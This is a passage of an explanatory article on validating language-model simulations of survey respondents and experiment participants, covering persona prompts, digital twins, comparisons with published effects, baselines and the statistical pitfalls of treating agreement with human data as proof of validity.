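# Heuristic validation of survey and experiment responses simulated by language models, and why matching published results does not show that a simulator is valid

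## What is heuristic validation of a simulated respondent?

Heuristic validation means trusting a language model to stand in for human survey respondents or experiment participants because its answers agreed with those of real people in an earlier comparison. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers now use these models to answer questionnaires and act as subjects in experiments. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025) lists uses in psychology, political polling, economics, software engineering and consumer research, under names such as "homo silicus" and "guinea pigbots".

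Researchers simulate respondents mostly to save money and time. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, whereas one of the early studies described below cost $29 to run. But simulated answers are useful only if they resemble what people would have said, and researchers have little need for a model where they already know what people said. Heuristic validation is a common way around this problem. If simulated answers match existing human data, researchers take that as a reason to trust the model where no human data exist. They disagree about how good a reason it is.

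A simulator is a language model together with its prompt (the text the model receives), its settings and any extra training the researcher has given it. The definition includes the prompt because changing the wording can change the answers, so evidence about one prompt may not apply to another. A simulated response is a single answer from a simulator, and a silicon sample is a set of such answers meant to stand in for a sample of some human population.

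### One simulation from start to finish

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which US citizens report how they voted, among other things. For each respondent to the 2016 wave, they wrote a short first-person description, called a persona prompt, based on that person's answers about race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, state of residence and a couple of other traits. A typical persona prompt, from another part of the same project, begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

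An unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", followed the description. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would finish it with Trump's name or Clinton's. In other studies, the model picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt may produce "Trump" on one run and "Clinton" on the next, and it takes a thousand or so runs to get a steady proportion. Reading the probability directly gives the same proportion in one step. The researchers repeated this for every respondent and averaged the results. The estimate was 43.2 per cent for Trump, compared with 47.7 per cent among the human respondents.

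The simulated Republican share was 39.1 per cent for 2012, against 40.4 in the survey, and 47.2 for 2020, against 41.2. Argyle and colleagues call such differences relatively small. They may well be for someone who wants to know which groups lean which way, but a pollster would consider six points a large error in the final figure for a candidate.

Why borrow the descriptions from real respondents at all? The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model asked about "people" in general would reflect the wrong mix. Write *V* for the vote and *B* for the background description. The overall vote share is then

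P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

Drawing the descriptions from a representative survey gives the correct P(B), but it does not improve P(V | B), the vote that the model predicts for a given background. A silicon sample can therefore contain exactly the right mix of people and still have all of them give the wrong answers. Argyle and colleagues state that the method depends on the model getting P(V | B) right.

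### Experiments, and the numbers that come out of them

The procedure for an experiment is much the same, except that the text changes from one condition to another. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) simulated the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The prompt explained the game, stated an offer (for instance, that Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4), and stopped where Ms. Huang decides. Each persona consisted only of a title and a surname. The researchers ran 10,000 pairs of names through all eleven whole-dollar offers. With the largest of five models, the simulated players almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to how people play. Smaller models produced about the same acceptance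 rate whatever the offer.

Researchers use such data to estimate several kinds of quantity. A population mean is the average answer over everyone in the group of interest. The vote share above is a population mean, with each answer coded as one or zero. A treatment effect is the difference in an outcome between an experimental condition and a control condition. For example, if 90 per cent of people accept an offer of $5 and 50 per cent accept $2, the lower offer has an effect of minus 40 percentage points.

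To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate a standardised effect size by dividing the treatment effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. A difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale has a standardised size of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25, and 0.5 if it is 10. So a simulator can get the difference exactly right and still produce too large a standardised effect because its answers vary too little.

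A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, such as the human and simulated effects across fifty experiments. It does not depend on scale, so it would be 1 even if a simulator doubled every human effect.

Reliability is also easy to confuse with validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 °C and which hardly anyone knows. With one of the newer models, most of the simulated participants gave the exact figure on each of ten questions. These answers were highly reliable, but they were not valid as a simulation of what people would guess. Another thousand runs would not have helped, because repetition reduces random error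 but not constant error.

### How researchers build a simulator

Persona prompting, as in the election example, is the method that takes the least preparation. It needs only a list of traits, with no special training and no data on particular individuals. It is meant to simulate groups. Argyle and colleagues expected the distribution of simulated answers to match the distribution of human answers, but they did not expect each simulated voter to match the person it was based on.

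A digital twin is a more ambitious simulation, meant to predict how one particular person would answer a new question. The researcher gives the model data about that person, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large sets of twins. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews, and Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people.

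Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of human behaviour, so that its predictions shift towards what participants did in past studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments for this purpose in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. A fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, which can include a persona.

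### The definition, in three steps

All these simulators raise the same problem of trust. What Hullman and colleagues call the heuristic approach to it comes down to three steps:

1. Take some cases for which both human answers and simulated responses exist, and compare them.
2. Judge that the match is good enough.
3. Use the simulator in a target setting (the questions, people, places and dates for which human data are missing) and treat its responses as if people had given them.

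The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is the move from the second step to the third without a stated account of when agreement on the cases compared carries over to the cases of interest. Hullman and colleagues call validation heuristic whether researchers state that the agreement carries over or only imply it. In one of their examples, Xie and colleagues found that GPT models reproduced the main effects in trust games, in which one player hands money to another in the hope of getting some back. They argued from this comparison that the models could be used to study the target setting, human trust more broadly.

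The second step has no agreed standard. Some researchers check that simulated effects point in the same direction as the human ones and pass the same significance test. Others correlate the sizes of the effects, ask judges to tell simulated answers from human ones, or have an expert judge whether the answers are plausible. A simulator can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a simulator that doubles every effect would match the human results on direction and correlation but not on size.

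Hullman and colleagues contrast heuristic validation with two other practices. In simulate-then-validate, researchers use simulated responses to pick the hypotheses and designs that look most promising, then test those on people. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers alongside a larger number of simulated ones, and use the human answers to measure the simulator's error and remove it from the estimate. In both practices some people eventually answer the question being studied, whereas heuristic validation relies on human answers to other questions, which the researcher hopes are similar enough.

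They conclude that heuristic validation is useful for much exploratory work but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman writes that researchers don't expect to present a result as causal without trying to meet the basic conditions for causal inference, and she sees no reason to be more lenient when the data come from a language model.

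### Where the practice came from

The reasoning is older than the name. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria:

- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer from a response the key traits in the persona prompt behind it.
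- The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in comparable human data.

They set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

Their evidence came from US politics. In one study, GPT-3 produced four words per persona describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people evaluated these lists mixed with human-written ones. They judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's. In the voting study, the correlation between simulated and reported votes (a version suited to yes-or-no data) was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. A third study gave the model eleven of a respondent's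 survey answers and had it predict the twelfth. It found associations between answers about as strong as those in the human data.

The voting correlations are high, but the persona prompts included the respondent's party and ideology, and a strong Democrat's vote is easy to guess. Pure independents are a harder test. Their correlations were 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in successive elections, and in the last of these, 2020, the simulated vote matched the reported one 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that political scientists expect these voters to be especially hard to predict, but this also means that the model did best where prediction was easiest.

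They concluded that language models can be used "prior to or in the absence of human data". Using a model before collecting human data is quite different from using it when there are none, and most of their examples concern the first use, such as trying out question wordings or finding relationships worth a proper study. They also limited the claim to topics on which someone has already established fidelity. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) is less careful, stating that high algorithmic fidelity suggests "by definition" that beliefs elicited from a model will generalise to real humans. A definition can't establish this, because fidelity measured on one set of questions applies only to those questions unless there is a reason to extend it.

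Aher and colleagues used experiments to find out which human behaviours a model reproduces and which it distorts. Besides the Ultimatum Game and the general-knowledge questions, they simulated judgements of sentences that are grammatical but look wrong at first reading ("The old man the boat"), and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person what seem to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's original, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation. That counts as a replication, but with only 40 participants, Milgram's 65 per cent has a margin of error of about fifteen points either way, so a simulated rate of 52 or 78 per cent would also have looked compatible.

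The Ultimatum Game simulation also produced a result that the benchmark did not cover. At an offer of $2, simulated men accepted about 60 per cent of the time when the proposer was a woman, while simulated women accepted about 20 per cent of the time when the proposer was a man. Human studies have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but the differences have been inconsistent. Aher and colleagues treat the gap mainly as a sign that the model responds systematically to names. A reader impressed by how well the overall acceptance rates fit the benchmark might easily take the gap for a discovery about men and women, which would be an example of heuristic validation.

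### How far the claims reach

The gap between what researchers check a simulator against and what they then use it to study varies widely. In the survey by Hullman and colleagues, the gap is small when researchers validate a simulator on one version of a game and then change the number of rounds or players. It is larger when they show that a simulator responds realistically to price changes and then use it to study consumer preferences in general. Others propose using simulators for questionnaires too long for people to finish, since a simulated respondent does not tire, or for surveys of elites and small minorities, who are hard to recruit. For this last idea, Hullman and colleagues cite *AI Behavioral Science* by Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025). However, the paper's November 2026 draft adds that simulation, prediction and other research uses each need their own kind of validation.

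Some researchers also want to simulate responses that they cannot collect from people, such as those of people in the past, attitudes in the future, or behaviour in versions of the Stanford Prison experiment (a 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners) with new levels of ethical risk. Aher and colleagues suggest that future models, if they are faithful enough, might help researchers study what to say to someone who is suicidal, where a trial on people would lead to deaths. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

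Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A researcher who changes a game from ten rounds to twelve can recruit fifty people to play it and compare their choices with the simulated ones. But there is little human data on small minorities that surveys rarely reach, and nobody can put a new question to the voters of 1936. A simulator is most useful in these last two cases, because researchers have few or no other ways to get answers. In an earlier post, from 2025, Hullman expected models to do reasonably well at filling in missing answers in an existing survey. She warned against expecting the same in new scenarios, but conceded that for brand new ones "we're stuck with heuristic approaches".

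## How closely have simulations matched the results of published experiments?

In the largest comparisons so far, language models have predicted which experimental treatments work better than others about as well as human forecasters. They have predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. The strongest evidence comes from a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published in *Nature* in July 2026.

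Researchers gathered 70 survey experiments from the United States, with a total of 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. Every experiment used a nationally representative sample and was preregistered, meaning that its plan was put on record before data collection. The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of a hypothetical American, the message from one condition of an experiment and the survey question. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would answer. The researchers compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each treatment effect.

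*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a strong correlation of 0.85 between the predictions and the actual effects, which means that the predictions account for about 72 per cent of the variation in those effects. Reports of some of these experiments may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also checked unpublished studies that could not have been, and found a correlation of 0.90. The *Nature* version confirms that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

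The preprint and the published article differ in size and slightly in what they conclude about human forecasters:

| | Hewitt and colleagues, 2024 preprint | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the 70 survey experiments | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Additional megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |
| Accuracy compared with human forecasters | equal or better | similar |

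The correlation of 0.85 comes from the preprint, which used slightly different data from the *Nature* paper. In the published comparison, the researchers pooled many people's forecasts. This is a demanding standard, because a pooled forecast is usually better than a typical individual's. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. That can happen when the model and the people make different mistakes. For example, if the true effect is 5 points and the model predicts 8 while people predict 3, the average prediction is 5.5, which is off by only half a point.

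GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

Another comparison suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had two models forecast the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, almost the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its immediate predecessor, was 0.07. A good result for one model is therefore not evidence about another, even one from the same company.

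### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation ignores scale, so it can be perfect even when every predicted effect is the wrong size. Suppose four campaign messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a simulator predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, but each prediction is double the true effect. A campaign using these predictions that needs a gain of at least 3 points to cover its costs would pay for the second message, which has a predicted effect of 4 points but a true effect of 2.

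According to Bickley, the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. If the factor were exactly two in every experiment, a researcher could correct the predictions by halving them. But the factor could average two and still be one in some experiments and four in others. Anyone who halves a prediction on a new topic is also assuming that a correction learned from American survey experiments applies there, which is itself a small instance of heuristic validation.

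Another response is to ignore effect sizes and use the simulator only to rank treatments. Hullman and colleagues caution that such rankings are coarser than they look. A correlation over many experiments can hide rankings that are backwards within each experiment. Suppose one experiment tests three weak messages, with true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and another tests three strong ones, with effects of 11, 12 and 13. A simulator predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first set and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. Both rankings are reversed, yet the correlation over all six effects is 0.95 because the simulator correctly predicts larger effects for the strong messages than for the weak ones.

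Someone choosing between messages for a single campaign needs to know how those messages rank against each other. Megastudies, which test many treatments at once on the same outcome, are closer to that situation. In the 15 megastudies that Ashokkumar and her co-authors added, the correlations were lower than in the survey experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. If the treatments in a megastudy have similar effects, they are hard for anyone to rank. A company that would otherwise ask a panel of experts may lose little by asking GPT-4, but it should not expect a correlation near 0.85.

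Researchers can also compare effect sizes with an equivalence test. They set a margin, such as 0.20 standard deviations in either direction, and the simulator passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the simulated and human effects lies within it. This is a stricter standard than correlation for large effects, but many effects in social science are so small that a prediction of zero can also pass. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, therefore compared GPT-4 with a rule that predicts no effect for every treatment. In their reanalysis of 70 experiments, that rule would have passed 72 per cent of the tests that GPT-4 passed.

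The zero rule passes whenever the confidence interval of the human effect already lies inside the margin. A researcher can therefore use the human data to identify, before running any simulation, which comparisons cannot distinguish a good simulator from one that ignores the treatment. GPT-4 showed some skill on the other, more informative comparisons. It passed 16 tests that the zero rule failed, while Shao and colleagues would have expected about 1.6 such passes from a simulator that did not respond to the treatments. However, its overall pass rate greatly overstates that skill.

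### Agreement on significance

Many researchers use a simpler measure than correlation, which is how often the simulated experiment leads to the same conclusion as the human one. Cui, Li and Zhou applied this measure to 156 psychology and management experiments in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024; final version in *Nature Computational Science*, 2025), using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. All the experiments were scenario-based, meaning that participants read about an invented situation and reported how they would react. Li recalls in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that the team chose scenarios because human participants don't need personal experience of them either.

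The three models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects. A main effect is the overall difference that one factor makes, such as lower motivation after criticism from a manager. Agreement on direction alone was about 80 per cent. The models reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, criticism might discourage new employees more than experienced ones. These rates come from nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 tests of interactions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between main effects and interactions.

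Other collections of experiments give similar figures. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of 84 of 111 published main effects (76 per cent), but only 6 of 22 interactions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares eleven models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. Larger and newer models generally did better. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5 failed to reproduce six of the nine experiments, while the largest reproduced seven. Nearly every model reproduced the finding that a product's profit affects how much of it people order, but even the strongest did poorly on some of the other experiments.

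The simulated effects in the study by Cui and colleagues were also too large. The researchers measured effect size with Fisher's z, a transformed version of the correlation between the experimental condition and the outcome, and the simulated values were about two to three times the human ones. A human correlation of 0.20, which is fairly ordinary in psychology, would become a simulated correlation of between 0.38 and 0.54, which would be remarkably large.

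Li attributes the inflation to the similarity of the simulated participants. People are distracted and vary a lot, whereas simulated participants all come from calls to the same model, so the differences between conditions come out larger and the differences within them smaller. Smaller differences within conditions are enough on their own to make a result significant more easily. With 100 participants in each condition and a 100-point scale, two averages must differ by about 7 points to reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level if the answers have a standard deviation of 25, but by only about 3 points if the standard deviation is 10. Researchers can also make the required difference as small as they like by running more simulated participants, which costs almost nothing.

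### What a significant simulated result is worth

A simulator that found every treatment effective would reproduce every published positive result. The rate of agreement on positive results therefore means little without the rate of agreement on null results, where the human experiment found no significant effect. Cui and colleagues report both rates, and found that when the original study had a null result, the models produced a significant one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases.

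These figures are close to the 73 to 81 per cent for main effects that people did show. Suppose a researcher uses a simulator to test 100 new hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and assume for now that the human null results are cases where there really is no effect. The published ranges cover three models, and each model's pair of rates lies within them, so the best and worst possible pairs set the limits.

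In the best pair, the model gives significant results for 81 per cent of true hypotheses and 68 per cent of false ones. It therefore gives about 24 significant results for the 30 true hypotheses and about 48 for the 70 false ones, so 34 per cent of its significant results are correct. In the worst pair, the rates are 73 and 83 per cent, and 22 of 80 significant results are correct, or 27 per cent. The researcher knew before running the simulation that 30 per cent of the hypotheses were true. A significant simulated result raises that figure by about four points in the best pair and lowers it by about three in the worst.

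Ordinary human experiments do much better on the same 100 hypotheses. If each has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they give 24 correct significant results and between three and four wrong ones, so about 87 per cent of their significant results are correct.

The calculation underrates the simulator, because some human studies with null results were too small to detect a real effect. Suppose this explains half of the null results and the simulator detects every missed effect. If 75 per cent of all the human null results come out significant in the simulation, the simulator must still find effects in half of the cases where none exist. A significant result would then raise the chance that a hypothesis is true from 30 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is some evidence for the hypothesis but does not confirm it.

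Published null results may also be unusual, because researchers tend to test ideas that sound plausible. A model trained on human writing may well predict the effects those researchers expected. It might be better at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but researchers seldom need a simulation for that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra significant results could partly reflect less noisy data, but warn that they may also come from overestimated effects. Less noise is an advantage only if the simulated difference corresponds to a human one, since it also makes a wrong answer look more certain.

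These results are consistent with the high correlation in the *Nature* study. A simulator's predicted effect sizes can provide useful information about which of two effects is larger, even if both come out significant. Reducing those sizes to "significant" or "not significant" discards most of this information.

The rates also fell sharply when experiments dealt with race, gender or ethics. The Tsinghua University team attributes this to the safeguards that companies build into their models. The models tended to choose ethically safe answers even after the team told them to ignore social norms. If the team is right, the average success rate over 156 experiments is a poor guide to how well a model would simulate a study of discrimination, where many participants may behave in ways that the model will not imitate.

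### Predicting the direction of field experiments

Most of these experiments ask people what they think or would do. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they give to a charity or find a job, and they can take months or years. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, containing 1,261 conclusions. The best model, GPT-4o, picked the right conclusion 78 per cent of the time.

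The model had to identify each published conclusion among three possible findings, rather than simulate participants. It received a description of the experiment (its goal, treatments, duration, participants, outcomes and procedure) and three options: the published conclusion, such as that housing vouchers reduce employment; the same conclusion with its direction reversed; and a statement that there was no relationship. In the better of two set-ups, the model listed the considerations that mattered before choosing. The researchers repeated every question 20 times and calculated the share of correct choices.

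Picking at random among the three options would be right 33 per cent of the time. Journals mostly publish effects, so a better strategy is to ignore the "no relationship" option and pick at random between the other two. This would be right nearly half the time if almost all the conclusions report an effect. The model clearly beat both strategies. It also did best on papers from 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023, but economists often circulate working papers well before they publish them, so the training data may have included some of these results.

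The 78 per cent refers only to the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions because earlier work had suggested that models struggle to predict magnitudes. For example, "job training increases income by 30%" became a claim that job training increases income. But a government deciding whether to fund job training needs to know whether it increases income by 3 per cent or by 30 per cent.

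Accuracy also varied widely between conclusions. The model was right nearly every time on 71 per cent of them and wrong nearly every time on 18 per cent. Of the conclusions at these two extremes, it got about 80 per cent right, hardly more than its overall average of 78 per cent, so a user who saw the same answer on 20 attempts out of 20 had little extra reason to trust it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are especially difficult for the model, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests, so avoiding those topics may not protect a user from errors. They used a regression, a statistical method that relates accuracy to several features of each conclusion at once, and found no significant effect of any topic by itself. In some cases, accuracy depended on the combination of topic and tone. For instance, accuracy on ethnicity was higher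 for positive conclusions in four of the six combinations of model and set-up.

For GPT-4o in its better set-up, the features together explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in accuracy, and the regression as a whole was not statistically significant. It also covered only 955 of the 1,261 conclusions, because Chen and colleagues used Claude to label the topics and its content filter blocked labels for the rest. The missing quarter probably includes many of the most sensitive conclusions, which the analysis was meant to examine. Cui and colleagues' results are better evidence that sensitive topics are harder to simulate, but neither study gives users a dependable way to know beforehand which predictions will fail.

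### Noise and false findings in the human results

All these comparisons treat the human result as the correct answer, but that result is an estimate, and its errors can make a simulator look worse or better than it is.

Sampling error usually makes a simulator look worse on correlation. Even a large experiment gives a slightly different effect each time researchers run it with new participants. The average experiment in the *Nature* archive had about 1,700 participants. With two equal groups, the margin of error on each effect would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and it would be wider with more groups.

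The effect of this noise on a correlation is easy to calculate. Reliability, expressed as a number, is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between treatments. Suppose that the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and the sampling errors have one of 2. The variances are the squares of these, 16 and 4, so the reliability is 16 / 20 = 0.8. If the simulated effects have no random noise of their own, then

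observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

A simulator whose predictions correlate 0.9 with the true effects would therefore correlate about 0.8 (0.9 × √0.8) with the measured ones. Even a perfect simulator would only reach 0.89. A correlation of 0.85 may therefore understate how well GPT-4 predicts the true effects, and a low correlation in a set of small studies may be due mostly to noise in the measured effects.

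Publication bias leaves the published literature with too many false findings and too many inflated ones. Journals accept significant results more readily than null ones, and a small study often reaches significance only because chance exaggerated the effect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), an article in *Nature*, reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The samples were so large that the median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but only 151 claims (55 per cent) held up. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, although the article notes that some decline is to be expected when researchers retest only positive results.

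Simulators reproduced around three quarters of published main effects, which is more than new samples of people did in the replication project. The experiments were different, and those in the simulation studies may be sounder. But if they replicate at the same rate, a simulator that was always right about human behaviour would reproduce 55 out of 100 published findings and contradict the other 45. A simulator that reproduced 76 would have to match at least 21 findings that do not hold up with people, and those mistakes would raise its score.

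A simulator could match a false finding because the researchers' reasons for expecting the result are usually common in the kind of writing that models learn from. The simulator may then be reproducing what educated people believe about human behaviour. Those beliefs are often correct, which would help to explain why models and expert forecasters perform so similarly. Where they are wrong, the simulation and the published study can agree even though both are mistaken.

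Inflated findings also affect comparisons of effect sizes. If the published human effects are two and a half times too large, as the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 would suggest, then a simulator that produces effects two to three times larger still is overestimating the true effects at least fivefold. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different sets of studies, but it shows why the ratio of simulated to published effects may understate how much a simulator overestimates.

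Some researchers take more account of these problems than others. Ashokkumar and colleagues used preregistered experiments and included unpublished ones, which reduces publication bias and makes their correlation more persuasive than a similar one from journal articles would be. Shao and colleagues account for the precision of each human result in their test. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* discusses publication bias and low statistical power as reasons interactions replicate poorly, and Hullman and colleagues warn that the human literature contains false positives. Chen and colleagues chose field experiments in economics partly for their large samples and careful design, but they still treat every published conclusion as correct.

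Simulators can be tested more directly on studies that other researchers have already tried to replicate. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) does this with 14 studies, of which nine had replicated and five had not. A good simulator should reproduce the nine and fail to reproduce the five. The paper uses the F1 score, which combines the share of studies labelled replicable that did replicate with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored up to 77 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 67. If "replicable" is the label that the score counts, a rule that calls all 14 studies replicable, knowing nothing about them, would score 78 per cent, slightly more than either model.

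## What do matches with individual answers and answer distributions measure?

Matches with individual answers measure how often a simulator gives the same answer as the person it simulates. Matches between distributions measure whether the share of each answer in a silicon sample is the same as in the human sample. A simulator can do well on one and badly on the other, and a rule that uses no information about the person or the product can score surprisingly high on either.

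### Accuracy compared with people's own consistency

The best-known individual scores come from digital twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants also took the survey again two weeks later. The researchers then calculated

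normalised accuracy = simulator's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

The original version of the study reported 85 per cent for twins built from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulators given only demographic traits reached about 70 per cent. Neither figure is the share of answers the simulator got right. The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives that share for several methods. The last column below divides each share by the participants' own consistency.

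| Method | Answers right | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulator with demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulator with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulator with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer achieves a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent without any knowledge of individuals. Using the interviews raises this to 87 per cent, a much smaller improvement than a reader might infer from the headline number. The interviews close half of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 points).

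This baseline has an advantage because it uses people's answers to the question, and nobody can know the most common answer to a new question without asking people. A demographic simulator that matches the baseline without any human answers to that question has therefore achieved something. But it has learned almost nothing about how participants differ, which a digital twin is meant to capture.

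Some of the twins' success comes from answers that participants had already stated or hinted at in their interviews. The interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. On economic games played for real money, the twins did no better than demographic simulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins based on interviews and surveys, 0.27 for simulators given only demographics, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

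Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that a person has an 80 per cent chance of answering yes on any occasion, whatever they said before. Two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulator that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80 / 68, or 118 per cent. People who remember their first answers will agree with themselves more often, which lowers the simulator's normalised accuracy. A simulator that scores 85 per cent may therefore be more than 15 points below the best possible score.

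Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, reported a similar figure using a different method. They asked 2,058 people 500 questions over three sessions and repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. Language-model twins, built from the participants' other answers, scored 71.72 per cent on the repeated questions. The participants scored 81.72 per cent against their own earlier answers, so the twins' score was 88 per cent of theirs.

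Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, or 72 per cent after the same division. It does so well because the measure gives partial credit for numerical answers:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale.

If someone chooses 4 on a five-point scale and their digital twin predicts 3, the twin scores 75 per cent. A twin that always predicts 3 scores at least 50 per cent. The digital twins closed 56 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own consistency, but random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, since always predicting the most common answer would usually score higher.

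An average over many tasks can hide large errors on particular ones. In one question, a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death prevents a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. A prediction that everyone would accept it would still be right for about 55 per cent of people. When asked to estimate how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. They therefore showed no sign of anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a later test of twins built from these data, measures correlation with each human counterpart as well as accuracy.

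Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins reproduced patterns across the whole sample. Answers from simulators based on demographics had 70 per cent of the spread of human answers, while answers from twins based on both interviews and surveys had 87 per cent. But in five experiments, these twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Accurate predictions of individuals therefore don't guarantee accurate estimates for a population.

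### Predicting choices that the model has not seen

Binz and colleagues tried to validate a simulator, Centaur, by testing how well it predicts people's choices. They built it by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then measured how much probability it gave to the choices people had made in data kept out of the training.

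The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options an even chance scores 0.69. On participants kept out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for existing cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists write to describe one kind of behaviour. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models.

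These participants were new, but their experiments were in the training data. Binz and colleagues therefore added tests that were further from the training data:

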